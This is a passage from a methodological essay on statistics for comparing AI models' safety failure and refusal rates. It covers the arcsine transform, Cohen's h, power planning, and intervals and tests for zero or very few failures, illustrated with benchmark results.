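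More seriously, the arcsine prediction fails for models with low starting rates. Fable 5.1's arcsine value changed by −0.329. The same change would take a model that started at 2.7% to zero, and one that started lower would get a negative arcsine value, which doesn't correspond to any rate. Squaring the sine removes the minus sign, so the formula still returns a plausible rate. A model with an API failure rate of 1% would get a prediction of 0.41%, five times the prediction for Opus 5, even though it started out safer than that model.

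Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, found this fault in other researchers' analysis of leaves, which related the share of leaf area lost to how long the leaves took to expand. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages predicted a loss of −1.3% for leaves that expanded in 19 days. The arcsine version predicted 0.42%, which is possible. But it predicted the same loss at 5.35 days and a larger loss for anything faster, even though the fitted slope was supposed to mean that slower leaves lose more. Every log-odds value, from minus infinity to infinity, converts back to a valid rate, and higher log-odds always give a higher rate.

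Warton and Hui conclude that ecologists should stop using the arcsine. For counts out of a known total they recommend logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds using the counts themselves. One reason is that its results are easy to interpret. In the leaf example, the log-odds slope meant that a tenfold increase in expansion time multiplied the odds of leaf loss by 5.5, whereas the arcsine slope had no simple interpretation. The argument is strong for an evaluator who models how failure rates depend on language, prompt and model size. It is weaker against using h to describe two measured rates, because that doesn't involve extrapolating a line past the end of the scale.

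Log-odds also suit probabilities read directly from a model's output. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) examines a model's moral judgments by comparing the probabilities it assigns to words such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In 59% of the test cases, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1, where changes in raw probability looked negligible but changes in log-odds were still informative. For example, a move from 0.1% to 1% is 0.9 percentage points but 2.3 units of log-odds. Because these probabilities come directly from the model rather than from counts, they avoid the exact zeros that can make log-odds undefined in a refusal test.

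### Results of exactly 0% or 100%

Two of the four scales don't work when a model has a perfect score. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. The raw difference is 0.09 percentage points and h is 0.060, but the failure ratio would require dividing by zero, and the log-odds of a 0% rate are minus infinity. If both models had refused 0%, the raw difference and h would be zero, and the ratio and log-odds gap would be undefined.

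The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small number. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, limit every count to between 0.5 and 0.5 less than the total before they take log-odds. With 1,000 requests, 0% then becomes 0.05%. Zhang and colleagues instead add 0.5 to every count of refusals and 1 to every total, so a model that refused all 655 of their harmful requests would get a rate of 99.92%. Higgins and colleagues describe a similar custom in medicine, where 0.5 is added to all four counts (events and non-events in both groups).

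These repairs give finite answers, but much of the result depends on the repair. The table compares a model that failed on 1% of requests with a model that never failed. The ratio and the log-odds use half a count in place of the zero, and the last column uses Anscombe's count-corrected arcsine.

| Requests per model | Failures | Failure ratio | Log-odds gap | h, plain | h, count-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
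| 300 | 3 and 0 | 6 | 1.80 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 10 and 0 | 20 | 3.01 | 0.200 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 100 and 0 | 200 | 5.31 | 0.200 | 0.188 |

Adding a quarter of a count instead of a half would double every ratio in the table and add 0.69 to every log-odds gap. A larger test with no failures can reasonably suggest a lower failure rate, but the claim that one model is 200 times safer than another would rest on a failure that never happened. Weber, Knapp and colleagues, in *Zero-cell corrections in random-effects meta-analyses*, call it well known that analysts should avoid such additions when combining studies, and note that the practice continues. Lin and Xu write that the correction can considerably affect pooled rates when events are rare.

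Whether the choice of constant matters depends on where the scores lie. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, squeezes scores into the range from 0.001 to 0.999 before taking log-odds. Changing the size of the squeeze by a factor of 100 left its rankings essentially the same. But the same squeeze would distort low over-refusal rates. It would cut the log-odds gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on the API from 1.89 to 1.29, because adding 0.1 percentage points more than doubles a rate of 0.09%.

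A perfect record also produces an infinite estimate in more elaborate models that use log-odds. *SORRY-Bench*, a page by the Stanford laboratory AIMS about a refusal benchmark, reports an analysis of 7,200 human-labelled responses by 31 language models to unsafe requests. The analysis uses a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct response equal the language model's score minus the difficulty of the request, plus an adjustment for the test condition. Eight of the 31 language models were scored the same on every item, so they have no finite estimate on this scale. If a language model's responses are all correct, raising its score always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite and the chart can only place it at the edge.

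Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009), in *Why add anything to nothing?*, proposed the arcsine difference to avoid the problem. They argue that it "handles zeros naturally", so medical reviewers could keep trials in which nobody in either group had the event. They also found that its estimated variance was more stable than that of the log-odds ratio, even for rare events. However, the estimates were biased when the two groups differed greatly in size. For rare events, they proposed a more cautious variance formula. Higgins and colleagues defend leaving trials with no events out of an analysis of ratios, since these trials provide no information about the relative risk.

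For a single pair of models, the finite h is convenient for a table or chart, but it can make a zero look more certain than it is. The plain h in the table is 0.200 whether the model with no failures answered 300 requests or 10,000, although the larger test rules out much lower failure rates. Sample size affects only the standard error of h, and when one count is zero, checking whether the gap could be due to chance requires a separate test.

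### What readers can understand

Most readers are familiar with percentage points and ratios. Odds are harder to understand, and Higgins and colleagues suggest converting an odds ratio into a risk ratio at a typical baseline rate before interpreting it. Few readers have an intuitive sense of radians, the unit of h. Lin and Xu list this lack of intuitive meaning first among the faults of arcsine scales, and Rücker and colleagues, who otherwise favour the arcsine difference, expected the same problem to limit its practical use.

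Familiarity would not solve the whole problem, because h has no fixed value in percentage points. To convert it, a reader needs one of the two rates:

higher rate = sin²(arcsin(√lower rate) + h/2)

The table applies this formula to an h of 0.1.

| Lower rate | Higher rate | Raw difference (points) | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.25 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.66% | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 2.24% | 1.24 | 2.2 |
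| 5% | 7.40% | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 54.99% | 4.99 | 1.1 |

The same h can therefore represent a difference of a quarter of a percentage point or of five percentage points. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will produce fallacious arguments, lists an h of 1.17 between Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates under two framings of a request. Even a value this large is ambiguous, since it fits a change from 0% to 30%, one from 22% to 78%, and many others. A reader can't use it to recover the number of refusals, or even to tell whether the model usually refused.

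Log-odds gaps and failure ratios also need a baseline, but nearly everyone understands a ratio of 2 as "twice as often". Counts per thousand are even easier to understand. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on about 53 of every 1,000 harmful requests and Opus 5 on about 37. A reader can work out the difference, the ratio or h from those two numbers, but can't recover the original rates from any one of these measures alone. An evaluator who plots results on an arcsine axis should therefore label it with the original percentages.

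## Planning the number of requests and reading effect-size labels

Cohen made h for planning studies, and that is still its best use. An evaluator chooses two failure rates that a test should be able to tell apart, then uses h to get a quick estimate of how many requests to run.

### From h to a number of requests

Planning starts with a target for power, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) proposed 80% as a convention, because lower power would miss too many real effects and higher power would probably require larger samples than researchers could collect. With the usual 5% significance level, this target accepts a 20% risk of missing a real difference but only a 5% risk of a false alarm. An evaluator checking whether a new model has become more dangerous may want a different balance, since missing a deterioration could do more damage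 than investigating unnecessarily.

With n separate requests for each model, the standard error of h is √(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured h of at least 1.96 standard errors. For the measured h to pass that line 80% of the time, the true h has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting h equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

requests per model ≈ 15.7/h²

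For 90% power, 15.7 becomes 21.0, so the test needs about a third more requests.

| Failure rates | h | Requests per model | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 50% | 0.020 | 39,200 | 20,000 and 19,600 |
| 20% and 10% | 0.284 | 195 | 39 and 20 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.083 | 2,250 | 45 and 23 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.059 | 4,540 | 45 and 23 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.026 | 22,800 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% and 0% | 0.200 | 390 | 4 and 0 |

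A one-point gap takes far fewer requests to detect near zero than near 50%, but detecting that a rare failure rate has halved still takes many. At low rates, the evaluator needs about 46 failures from the worse model and 23 from the better one, whatever the rate. The number of requests per model is roughly 46 divided by the higher rate, so each tenfold fall in the rate requires ten times as many requests.

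Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that existing safety tests are often too small to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. Across eight audited test suites, the power to detect this drop ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. Kaur puts the required size at about 4,670 prompts per model, which is within 3% of the figure calculated from h.

Comparing models on still rarer failures takes far more answers. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), one language model failed on 0.0254% of the variants of a school-level maths problem and another on 0.0328%. By the h formula, telling those two rates apart would take about 830,000 answers per model. The study used an evaluation size of one million, along with importance sampling, which draws failure-prone cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

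The formula can also be solved for h to find the smallest difference that a test of a given size can detect. Anthropic's elections test had 300 harmful requests. With 300 per model, the smallest h the test can detect with 80% power is 0.229, so if one model fails on 1% of requests, the other would have to fail on about 4.5%. With 1,000 requests per model, the second rate would have to be about 2.6%.

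Often one of the samples already exists because the older model was tested months ago. If equal samples would need n requests each and the old sample has m, the new one needs n × m/(2m − n), according to Cohen (1988), *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*. To tell 2% from 1% with 80% power, the new model needs about 1,450 requests if the old model was tested on 5,000. If the old model was tested on only 1,000, the formula gives a negative number, which means the old result is too noisy for any amount of new testing to reach 80% power.

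### When the formula gives too few requests

The last row of the table gives too few requests. The formula gives about 390 requests per model to tell a 1% failure rate from 0%, which would produce about four failures from the worse model. But Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the counts, requires at least six failures against none for significance at the two-sided 5% level. The chance of getting six or more is only about 20%, compared with the planned power of 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 790 requests per model, twice as many.

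The formula fails here because it assumes that the evaluator tests h against its approximate standard error. With 390 requests per model, two failures for one model and none for the other would be significant on that test. Yet if two equally safe models produce two failures between them, both will come from the same model half the time.

The error is much smaller when both models produce a reasonable number of failures. For failure rates of 2% and 1%, with 2,250 requests per model, Fisher's test has about 75% power instead of 80%. Roughly 2,500 requests per model would raise the power to 80%.

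A planned rate of exactly 0% is also optimistic. If the better model's true rate is 0.1%, the formula gives about 835 requests instead of 390. An evaluator who expects a perfect score should therefore try a few small non-zero rates before choosing a sample size.

*KinyaMed* (2026) shows how much the assumed true rate matters when checking one system against a fixed standard. The system must catch more than 91% of critical cases, and it passes only if the lower end of an exact 95% interval is above 91%. For 80% power, the test needs 365 cases if the true rate is 95%, 1,535 if it is 93%, and 145 if it is 97%. The h formula for a single measured rate, 7.85/h², gives about 313, 1,440 and 115 cases, in the same order, which is 6% to 21% too few.

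The safest approach is to simulate the test that the evaluator intends to use:

1. Choose a plausible true failure rate for each model and a number of requests.
2. Draw a random number of failures for each model from the binomial distribution, and run the planned test on the two counts.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when the power is near 80%.
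4. Increase the number of requests until the power reaches the target and stays there.

Failures come in whole numbers, so adding a few requests can raise the number of failures needed for significance and so reduce the power of an exact test. *KinyaMed* therefore requires at least 80% power at the chosen sample size and at each of the next nine. It also warns against counting near-copies as separate cases. Its own rows came from a small set of seed phrases, so the effective sample size was closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows.

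### Small, medium and large

Cohen labelled an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant the labels for researchers who had to choose an effect size for planning and had no better basis for the choice. He wanted a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, a small one to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large one to be as far above medium as small was below it. In the 1988 handbook, he admits that the numbers had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition" and advises readers to avoid the labels if they can and to use values from theory or experience in their own field.

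The handbook's interpretation of the labels also covers only rates between 5% and 95%, and many safety results fall outside that range. Within it, an h of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of 5 to 10 percentage points, such as 5% against 10% or 40% against 50%.

A model with a failure rate below 1% can't achieve even a "small" effect by eliminating every failure, because a fall from 1% to 0% has an h of 0.200, Cohen's threshold for "small". A fall to 0% is a "medium" effect only if the starting rate is at least 6.1%, and a "large" one only if it is at least 15.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on harmful requests less than half as often as Opus 4, but the h between them was only 0.109, about half the threshold for "small".

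An h of 0.2 can still be a sensible target for rates in the middle of the scale. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer that guides a chatbot's responses when a user shows signs of self-harm or of harming others. They took 0.2 as the smallest effect that would matter clinically and planned for 197 conversations per model, comparing responses to the same conversations with and without the layer. Without it, GPT-5-chat responded appropriately an estimated 62.9% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 28.3%. From either starting point, an h of 0.2 is a gain of about nine percentage points. The actual gains were much larger, to 88.5% and 87.5%. But if models fail on only 0.5% of requests, no improvement can reach the same threshold, because even eliminating every failure gives an h below 0.2.

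The labels mean very little for severe harms. Cohen made a similar point with a medical example in which 55% of treated patients survive, compared with 45% of untreated patients. That difference has an h of 0.2 and counts as small, though most people would consider it important. Cohen concluded that the size of an effect can only be judged in context. Whether a fall from 1% to 0% is a small improvement depends on what the harmful responses contain, which h does not measure.

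A better threshold for severe harms is a failure rate that the developer would consider unacceptable, chosen before the test. Sometimes checking it would take more prompts than the developer can run. Kaur calculates that for true failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test of 100,000 prompts with no failures would not halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than half of it. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

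Researchers don't use the labels consistently, so an h of 0.3 can be moderate in one study and small in another. Naylor and colleagues call values below 0.2 negligible, values from 0.2 to 0.5 moderate and values above 0.5 high. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes all its values below 0.5 as small and takes them as a sign of limited practical impact.

### How DeflectBench used h

*DeflectBench* (August 2026) is a useful test of whether h adds anything to refusal rates, because its results include both very large and very small changes. It asked four models to deflect 80 claims using a named fallacy, such as attacking the speaker. The baseline was the plain request. Other versions presented the model as a debate coach, mentioned a political campaign or stated an intention to manipulate an opponent. With three fallacies and five runs per prompt, each model gave about 1,200 responses to each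 version.

The table gives the refusal rates, with h for the comparison with the plain request and the benchmark's label in brackets. The benchmark did not label h values below 0.2.

| Model | Plain request | Debate coach | Political campaign | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.6% | 0.6% (1.17, large) | 85.2% (1.03, large) | 66.2% (0.58, medium) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 0.0% (1.22, large) | 100.0% (1.92, large) | 99.9% (1.86, large) |
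| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% (0.00) | 0.1% (0.08) | 1.1% (0.21, small) |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% (0.00) | 0.0% (0.00) | 0.1% (0.08) |

For Claude and GPT-5.5, h hardly changes the interpretation of the results. A fall from 37.6% to 0.6%, for example, is clearly large without an effect size. It does, however, reverse the order of Claude's two biggest shifts. The political version moved the refusal rate by 47.6 points and the coach version by 37.0, but the coach version has the higher h because it brought the rate close to zero. *DeflectBench* labels both shifts large and doesn't discuss the reversal.

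DeepSeek is the only case where the label and the text disagree. Its refusal rate rose from 0.0% to 1.1% when the request mentioned manipulation, a change labelled "small", yet the discussion of the results reports "no meaningful change" for DeepSeek and Grok. The rise was about 13 refusals in 1,200 responses, against none for the plain request. If the responses were independent, a split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance. DeepSeek refused no prompt more than once in its five runs, so the refusals were spread across about 13 prompts. The change was probably real, but a model that refuses about one request in 90 is still very compliant, so the text is a better guide to its behaviour than the label.

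The two values of 0.08 are harder to defend as effect sizes because each compares about two refusals in 1,200 responses with none, a difference that could easily be chance. A fall from 2% to 1% has almost the same h, but in a test of this size it would mean 12 failures instead of 24.

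## Testing a difference when failures are few or absent

In Anthropic's July 2026 elections test, Claude Fable 5 failed on 2 of 300 harmful requests on the API, and the other four models never failed. If one model failed on 2 of 300 independent responses and another on none of 300, the difference would be significant under a test based on the plain arcsine, with a p-value of 0.045, but not under Fisher's exact test, which gives 0.50. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally safe. The arcsine test goes wrong because its standard error, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), is unreliable when failures are this scarce.

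### Where the constant variance breaks down

The arcsine value of a measured rate is supposed to have a variance of 1/n, so n times the true variance should equal 1. This is easy to check for rare failures. The number of failures X then closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of failures, λ. The arcsine value is about 2√(X/n), so

n × variance ≈ 4 × (λ − (average of √X)²)

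The table gives the result for several values of λ, along with the same calculation for Anscombe's arcsine, which adds 3/8 to the failure count.

| Expected failures | n × variance, plain arcsine | n × variance, count-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

With one or two expected failures, the plain arcsine varies about 60% more than it should. With 0.1 expected failures, it varies much less.

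Failure counts are whole numbers, and near zero, consecutive counts are far apart on the arcsine scale. Measured in the standard errors given by the formula, a test with no failures is at 0, one failure is at 2.0, two are at 2.8 and three are at 3.5. The first failure therefore moves the result by two standard errors, while the eleventh moves it by only 0.3. When a test has 0.1 expected failures, 90% of runs find none, so the arcsine value rarely changes between runs. With one expected failure, 37% of runs find none, 37% find one and the rest find more, so the value often crosses the gap between zero and one failure, which is the widest on the scale.

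The count correction works well from about two expected failures upwards. Below that, the variance is smaller than the formula assumes, so the test is too cautious, which in a safety comparison is usually better than finding a difference too readily. An evaluator can't correct the standard error by looking up the right row, because λ is unknown. A test with no failures is likely when λ = 0.1, but it also happens 5% of the time when λ = 3.

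### What no failures in 300 requests can rule out

Suppose a model has answered 300 harmful requests without a failure. The usual confidence interval for its failure rate then has zero width. It is more useful to ask how high the true failure rate could be before seeing no failures in 300 requests would be surprising.

A model with failure rate p has no failures in n independent requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small rates, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model has no failures in 300 requests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests without a failure.

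The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934), extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or more would have that chance. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. For 300 requests, this is 1.22%. The rule of three gives a lower figure only because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Either convention is fine, but a report should state which one it uses.

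The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but drops the other shortcut in the usual interval. Instead of computing the standard error from the measured rate, it tries every possible true rate p and keeps those for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 of that p's own standard errors. With no failures, the condition is

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and solving gives p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 1.26% for 300 requests. The interval never has zero width, because a rate above zero always has a standard error above zero.

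With no failures in 300 requests, the plain arcsine interval has an upper limit of 0.32%. This limit is the rate whose arcsine value is 1.96/√n. The rate is about 0.96/n, less than a third of the 3/n given by the rule of three. A model with a true failure rate of 0.32% would have no failures in 300 requests 38% of the time, so seeing none is no reason to rule out that rate or one slightly higher.

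| 95% interval for the failure rate | 0 failures in 300 | 3 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% to 0% | −0.13% to 2.13% |
| Plain arcsine | 0% to 0.32% | 0.19% to 2.44% |
| Count-corrected arcsine | 0% to 0.84% | 0.25% to 2.62% |
| Count-corrected arcsine with continuity correction | 0% to 1.22% | 0.17% to 2.87% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.34% to 2.90% |
| Exact | 0% to 1.22% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

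The continuity correction in the fourth row widens the interval by half a failure in each direction, because failures are counted in whole numbers. The arcsine interval then nearly matches the exact one. Pires and Amado (2008) found the same close match when they compared twenty methods in *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion*. The arcsine scale can therefore produce a good interval for a run with no failures, but only after two corrections, while common statistical software calculates the exact interval in one line of code.

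### How often the intervals miss the true rate

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Its coverage is the share of tests in which it actually does. The coverage for a given true rate and number of requests is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate, so calculating it doesn't require simulation.

If a model fails on 1% of requests and is tested on 100, the usual interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time and the plain arcsine interval 62%. Nearly all the misses occur when the test has no failures, which happens 37% of the time. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time and the exact interval 98%.

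The usual interval's coverage generally improves with more requests, but not steadily. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 requests and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from tests that find exactly one failure, which are about 15% of all tests. In those tests, the interval extends up to about 2.958 failures. The expected number is 2.955 with 591 requests and 2.960 with 592, so the extra request puts the true rate just outside the interval. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 requests and drops to 85.2% at 954. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which numbers of requests to avoid.

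Pires and Amado calculated coverage for every number of requests n from 10 to 1,000, at 5,000 true rates between 0.01% and 50%. The lowest coverage for the plain arcsine interval was about 60%, which occurs when the true rate is just above 0.96/n. The interval then misses the true rate whenever the test finds no failures, which happens 38% of the time, and in the occasional test with four or more. The coverage of the exact interval and the twice-corrected arcsine interval never fell noticeably below 95%, and was often well above it.

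Brown and colleagues found that the coverage of the count-corrected arcsine interval drops to zero when the true rate is close enough to 0% or 100%, and that the plain version does much worse. This is partly because of how they convert the limits back into rates. When a run has no failures, the lower limit on the arcsine scale is negative, and squaring its sine turns it into a positive rate, 0.045% for 300 requests. The interval for a model that almost never fails then excludes its true rate almost every time. Pires and Amado avoid this by setting the lower limit to zero when there are no failures. Any code that computes an arcsine interval should do the same.

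The Wilson interval also has poor coverage at some very low rates. With one failure in n requests, its lower limit is about 0.18/n. If the true rate is just below that, the interval misses it whenever the test finds a failure, and coverage falls to 84%. For 300 requests, this happens at a true rate of about 0.06%. These misses make a very safe model look slightly worse than it is, whereas the plain arcsine interval's misses make a model look safer than it is. Brown and colleagues suggest a lower limit of 0.051/n for a single failure, which removes the worst drop in coverage.

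*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) says the choice is generally between an exact interval, whose coverage never falls below 95%, and a shorter one whose coverage is 95% only on average. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on the guarantee. When there are no failures, though, the guarantee doesn't require a higher upper limit. For 0 failures in 300, the exact limit is slightly lower than Wilson's. An evaluator who wants to report how high a model's failure rate could be despite a perfect score therefore has good reason to use the exact limit.

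### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. For counts, the convenient prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the probability of x failures in n requests is proportional to pˣ × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

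Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* failures and *b* passes to the data. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible.

After 0 failures in 300, the uniform prior becomes Beta(1, 301). The chance that the true rate exceeds p is (1 − p)³⁰¹, which is nearly the expression behind the rule of three. There is a 4.9% chance that the failure rate is above 1%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 0.008% to 1.22%. The lower end is above zero only because this interval leaves out 2.5% on each side. For an upper limit alone, leaving out the top 5% instead gives 0.99%.

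The prior matters a lot when there are no failures. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, is Beta(1/2, 1/2). Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of the arcsine transform, so it is uniform on the arcsine scale. It adds half a failure instead of a whole one, which lowers the upper limit of the central 95% interval from 1.22% to 0.83%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Jeffreys interval in general, but they consider its upper limit for zero failures too low and replace it with the exact one. With three failures in 300, the two priors give upper limits of 2.88% and 2.64%, so the choice matters much less.

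In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that language-model evaluators should replace the usual interval with Bayesian intervals, or with Wilson's for a single rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in the smallest tests, and the exact interval was wider than necessary.

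The uniform prior had an advantage in this comparison because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution. To check this, they repeated the simulations with other distributions and with fixed rates. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide for small tests but generally did no worse than the usual intervals.

These results show little about models with very low failure rates. Only about 2% of evenly spread rates lie within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and the highest fixed rate in the simulations was 95%. The usual interval's 92.5% coverage is an average over the whole scale, so it greatly overstates how well the interval works for a good safety score. With the same 100 questions and a 1% failure rate, its coverage is 63%, compared with 92% for both the uniform-prior and Wilson intervals.

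The paper's full title advises against the usual interval with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming an exact cut-off because the right number depends on the setting. In safety tests, it depends mainly on the number of failures, so even 600 requests may not be enough. The drop to 79.2% happened with 592 requests, when about three failures were expected. The usual interval would not have this problem with 600 requests and 100 failures.

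### When resampling finds no variation

The bootstrap fails at a perfect score. It estimates the uncertainty in a rate by drawing many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measuring how much the rate varies between them. If every observed response is a refusal, every new sample contains only refusals, so the estimated uncertainty is zero no matter how many samples are drawn.

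Dahir (2026) ran into this problem in *SomaliBench Eval*, which tested four models on 100 harmful prompts, each written in English and Somali. Two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, refused all 100 English prompts. All 10,000 bootstrap samples therefore gave a refusal rate of 100%, so Dahir sensibly reported Wilson intervals of 96% to 100% for those two results instead. The exact interval would be almost the same. Under either interval, a model that refused all 100 prompts could still fail to refuse nearly 4% of similar prompts.

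Dahir kept the bootstrap for the other rates, so the table mixes two methods. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 96 of the 100 English prompts, which gives a bootstrap interval of 92% to 99% and a Wilson interval of 90% to 98%. The bootstrap is still unreliable when there are only a few failures, so Wilson intervals would be better for every rate. The main finding holds either way, because refusal rates were 40 to 93 points lower in Somali.

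### Comparing two small counts

Suppose a second model fails on three of 300 separate requests, while the first still has no failures. Four common tests give very different results.

The plain arcsine test divides h by its standard error. Here h is 0.200 and the standard error is 0.082, which gives 2.45 standard errors and a p-value of 0.014. The count-corrected version gives 1.74 standard errors and a p-value of 0.08. The ordinary pooled test divides the raw difference by a standard error that assumes the models are equally safe, with a shared failure rate estimated at 3 in 600, or 0.5%. It also gives 1.74 standard errors and a p-value of 0.08.

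Fisher's exact test does not use standard errors. It fixes the total at three failures and calculates how likely each split between the two models would be if they were equally safe. Each failure would then be about equally likely to come from either model, so the chance that all three come from the same model, which is the test's p-value, is about 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%.

If two equally safe models produce three failures between them, all three will come from the same model one time in four, so a result of three failures against none is weak evidence of a difference. The plain arcsine makes this evidence look strong because it places zero so far from every other result. Under the transform, a model with x failures differs from a model with none by about √(2x) standard errors, so two failures are enough for significance.

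The table compares the tests when each model receives 300 requests. The last column shows how often each test would wrongly give a significant difference if both models had a true failure rate of 1 in 300. For a test at the 5% level, this should happen at most 5% of the time.

| Test | p-value, 3 failures against 0 | Fewest failures against 0 for significance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arcsine | 0.014 | 2 | 19% |
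| Count-corrected arcsine | 0.08 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Pooled raw difference | 0.08 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Fisher's exact | 0.25 | 6 | 0.04% |

The plain arcsine test produces almost four times as many false positives as it should. An evaluator who used it to check a new model on 20 harm categories, each with about one expected failure per model, would find about four differences even if nothing had changed.

Rücker and colleagues valued the arcsine difference for being finite, but a test also needs a standard error that matches the real variation.

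Fisher's test has the opposite fault. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but a few failures can be split between two models in only a few ways, so the actual rate is often far lower. With five failures in all, even the most lopsided split has a p-value of 0.06, so no result can be significant. Bowyer and colleagues call the test overly conservative. They cite a 1969 proof by Altham that it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, where one prior favours perfect performance by the first model and the other favours the worst possible performance by the second. When they converted the test into intervals for the odds ratio, 1.9% of the intervals were infinitely wide even with 100 questions per model.

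They prefer to compare two models by drawing random values from each model's posterior and subtracting them. For 0 and 3 failures in 300 trials each, with uniform priors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The same draws give a 94% probability that the model with no observed failures has the lower true failure rate.

An evaluator can answer a more natural question with that figure than with a p-value, but the calculation treats the two failure rates as unrelated before the test. Two versions of the same model probably have similar failure rates, and a prior that reflected this would pull the probability closer to 50%. An evaluator with good evidence from earlier versions could build such a prior, but would need to report it so that readers could judge whether it was fair.

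Changing the test or scale doesn't add information. Every method uses the same four numbers (two failure counts and two totals), and the p-values differ because the methods approximate, or condition on, different things. An evaluator who tries several methods and reports the smallest p-value hasn't found a more sensitive one. Getting a firmer answer than "three failures against none" requires running more requests.

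### From a borderline case to ample failures

The choice of test could have changed the conclusion of a recent safety comparison. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases when an added "orchestration" layer applied the correct policy, against 1 in 72 for the unmodified models. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.116, or 0.579 after adjustment for the other safety comparisons. The difference was 6.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 points by Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals. *PresenceBench* called the result "hypothesis-generating" and did not claim that the layer made the models less safe.

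The table shows what the other tests would have given if they had treated the two sets of cases as independent. It also includes a larger comparison, in which one model fails on 40 of 2,000 requests and another on 20 of 2,000.

| Test | p-value, 6 of 72 against 1 of 72 | p-value, 40 of 2,000 against 20 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain arcsine | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| Count-corrected arcsine | 0.050 | 0.009 |
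| Pooled raw difference | 0.053 | 0.009 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.116 | 0.013 |

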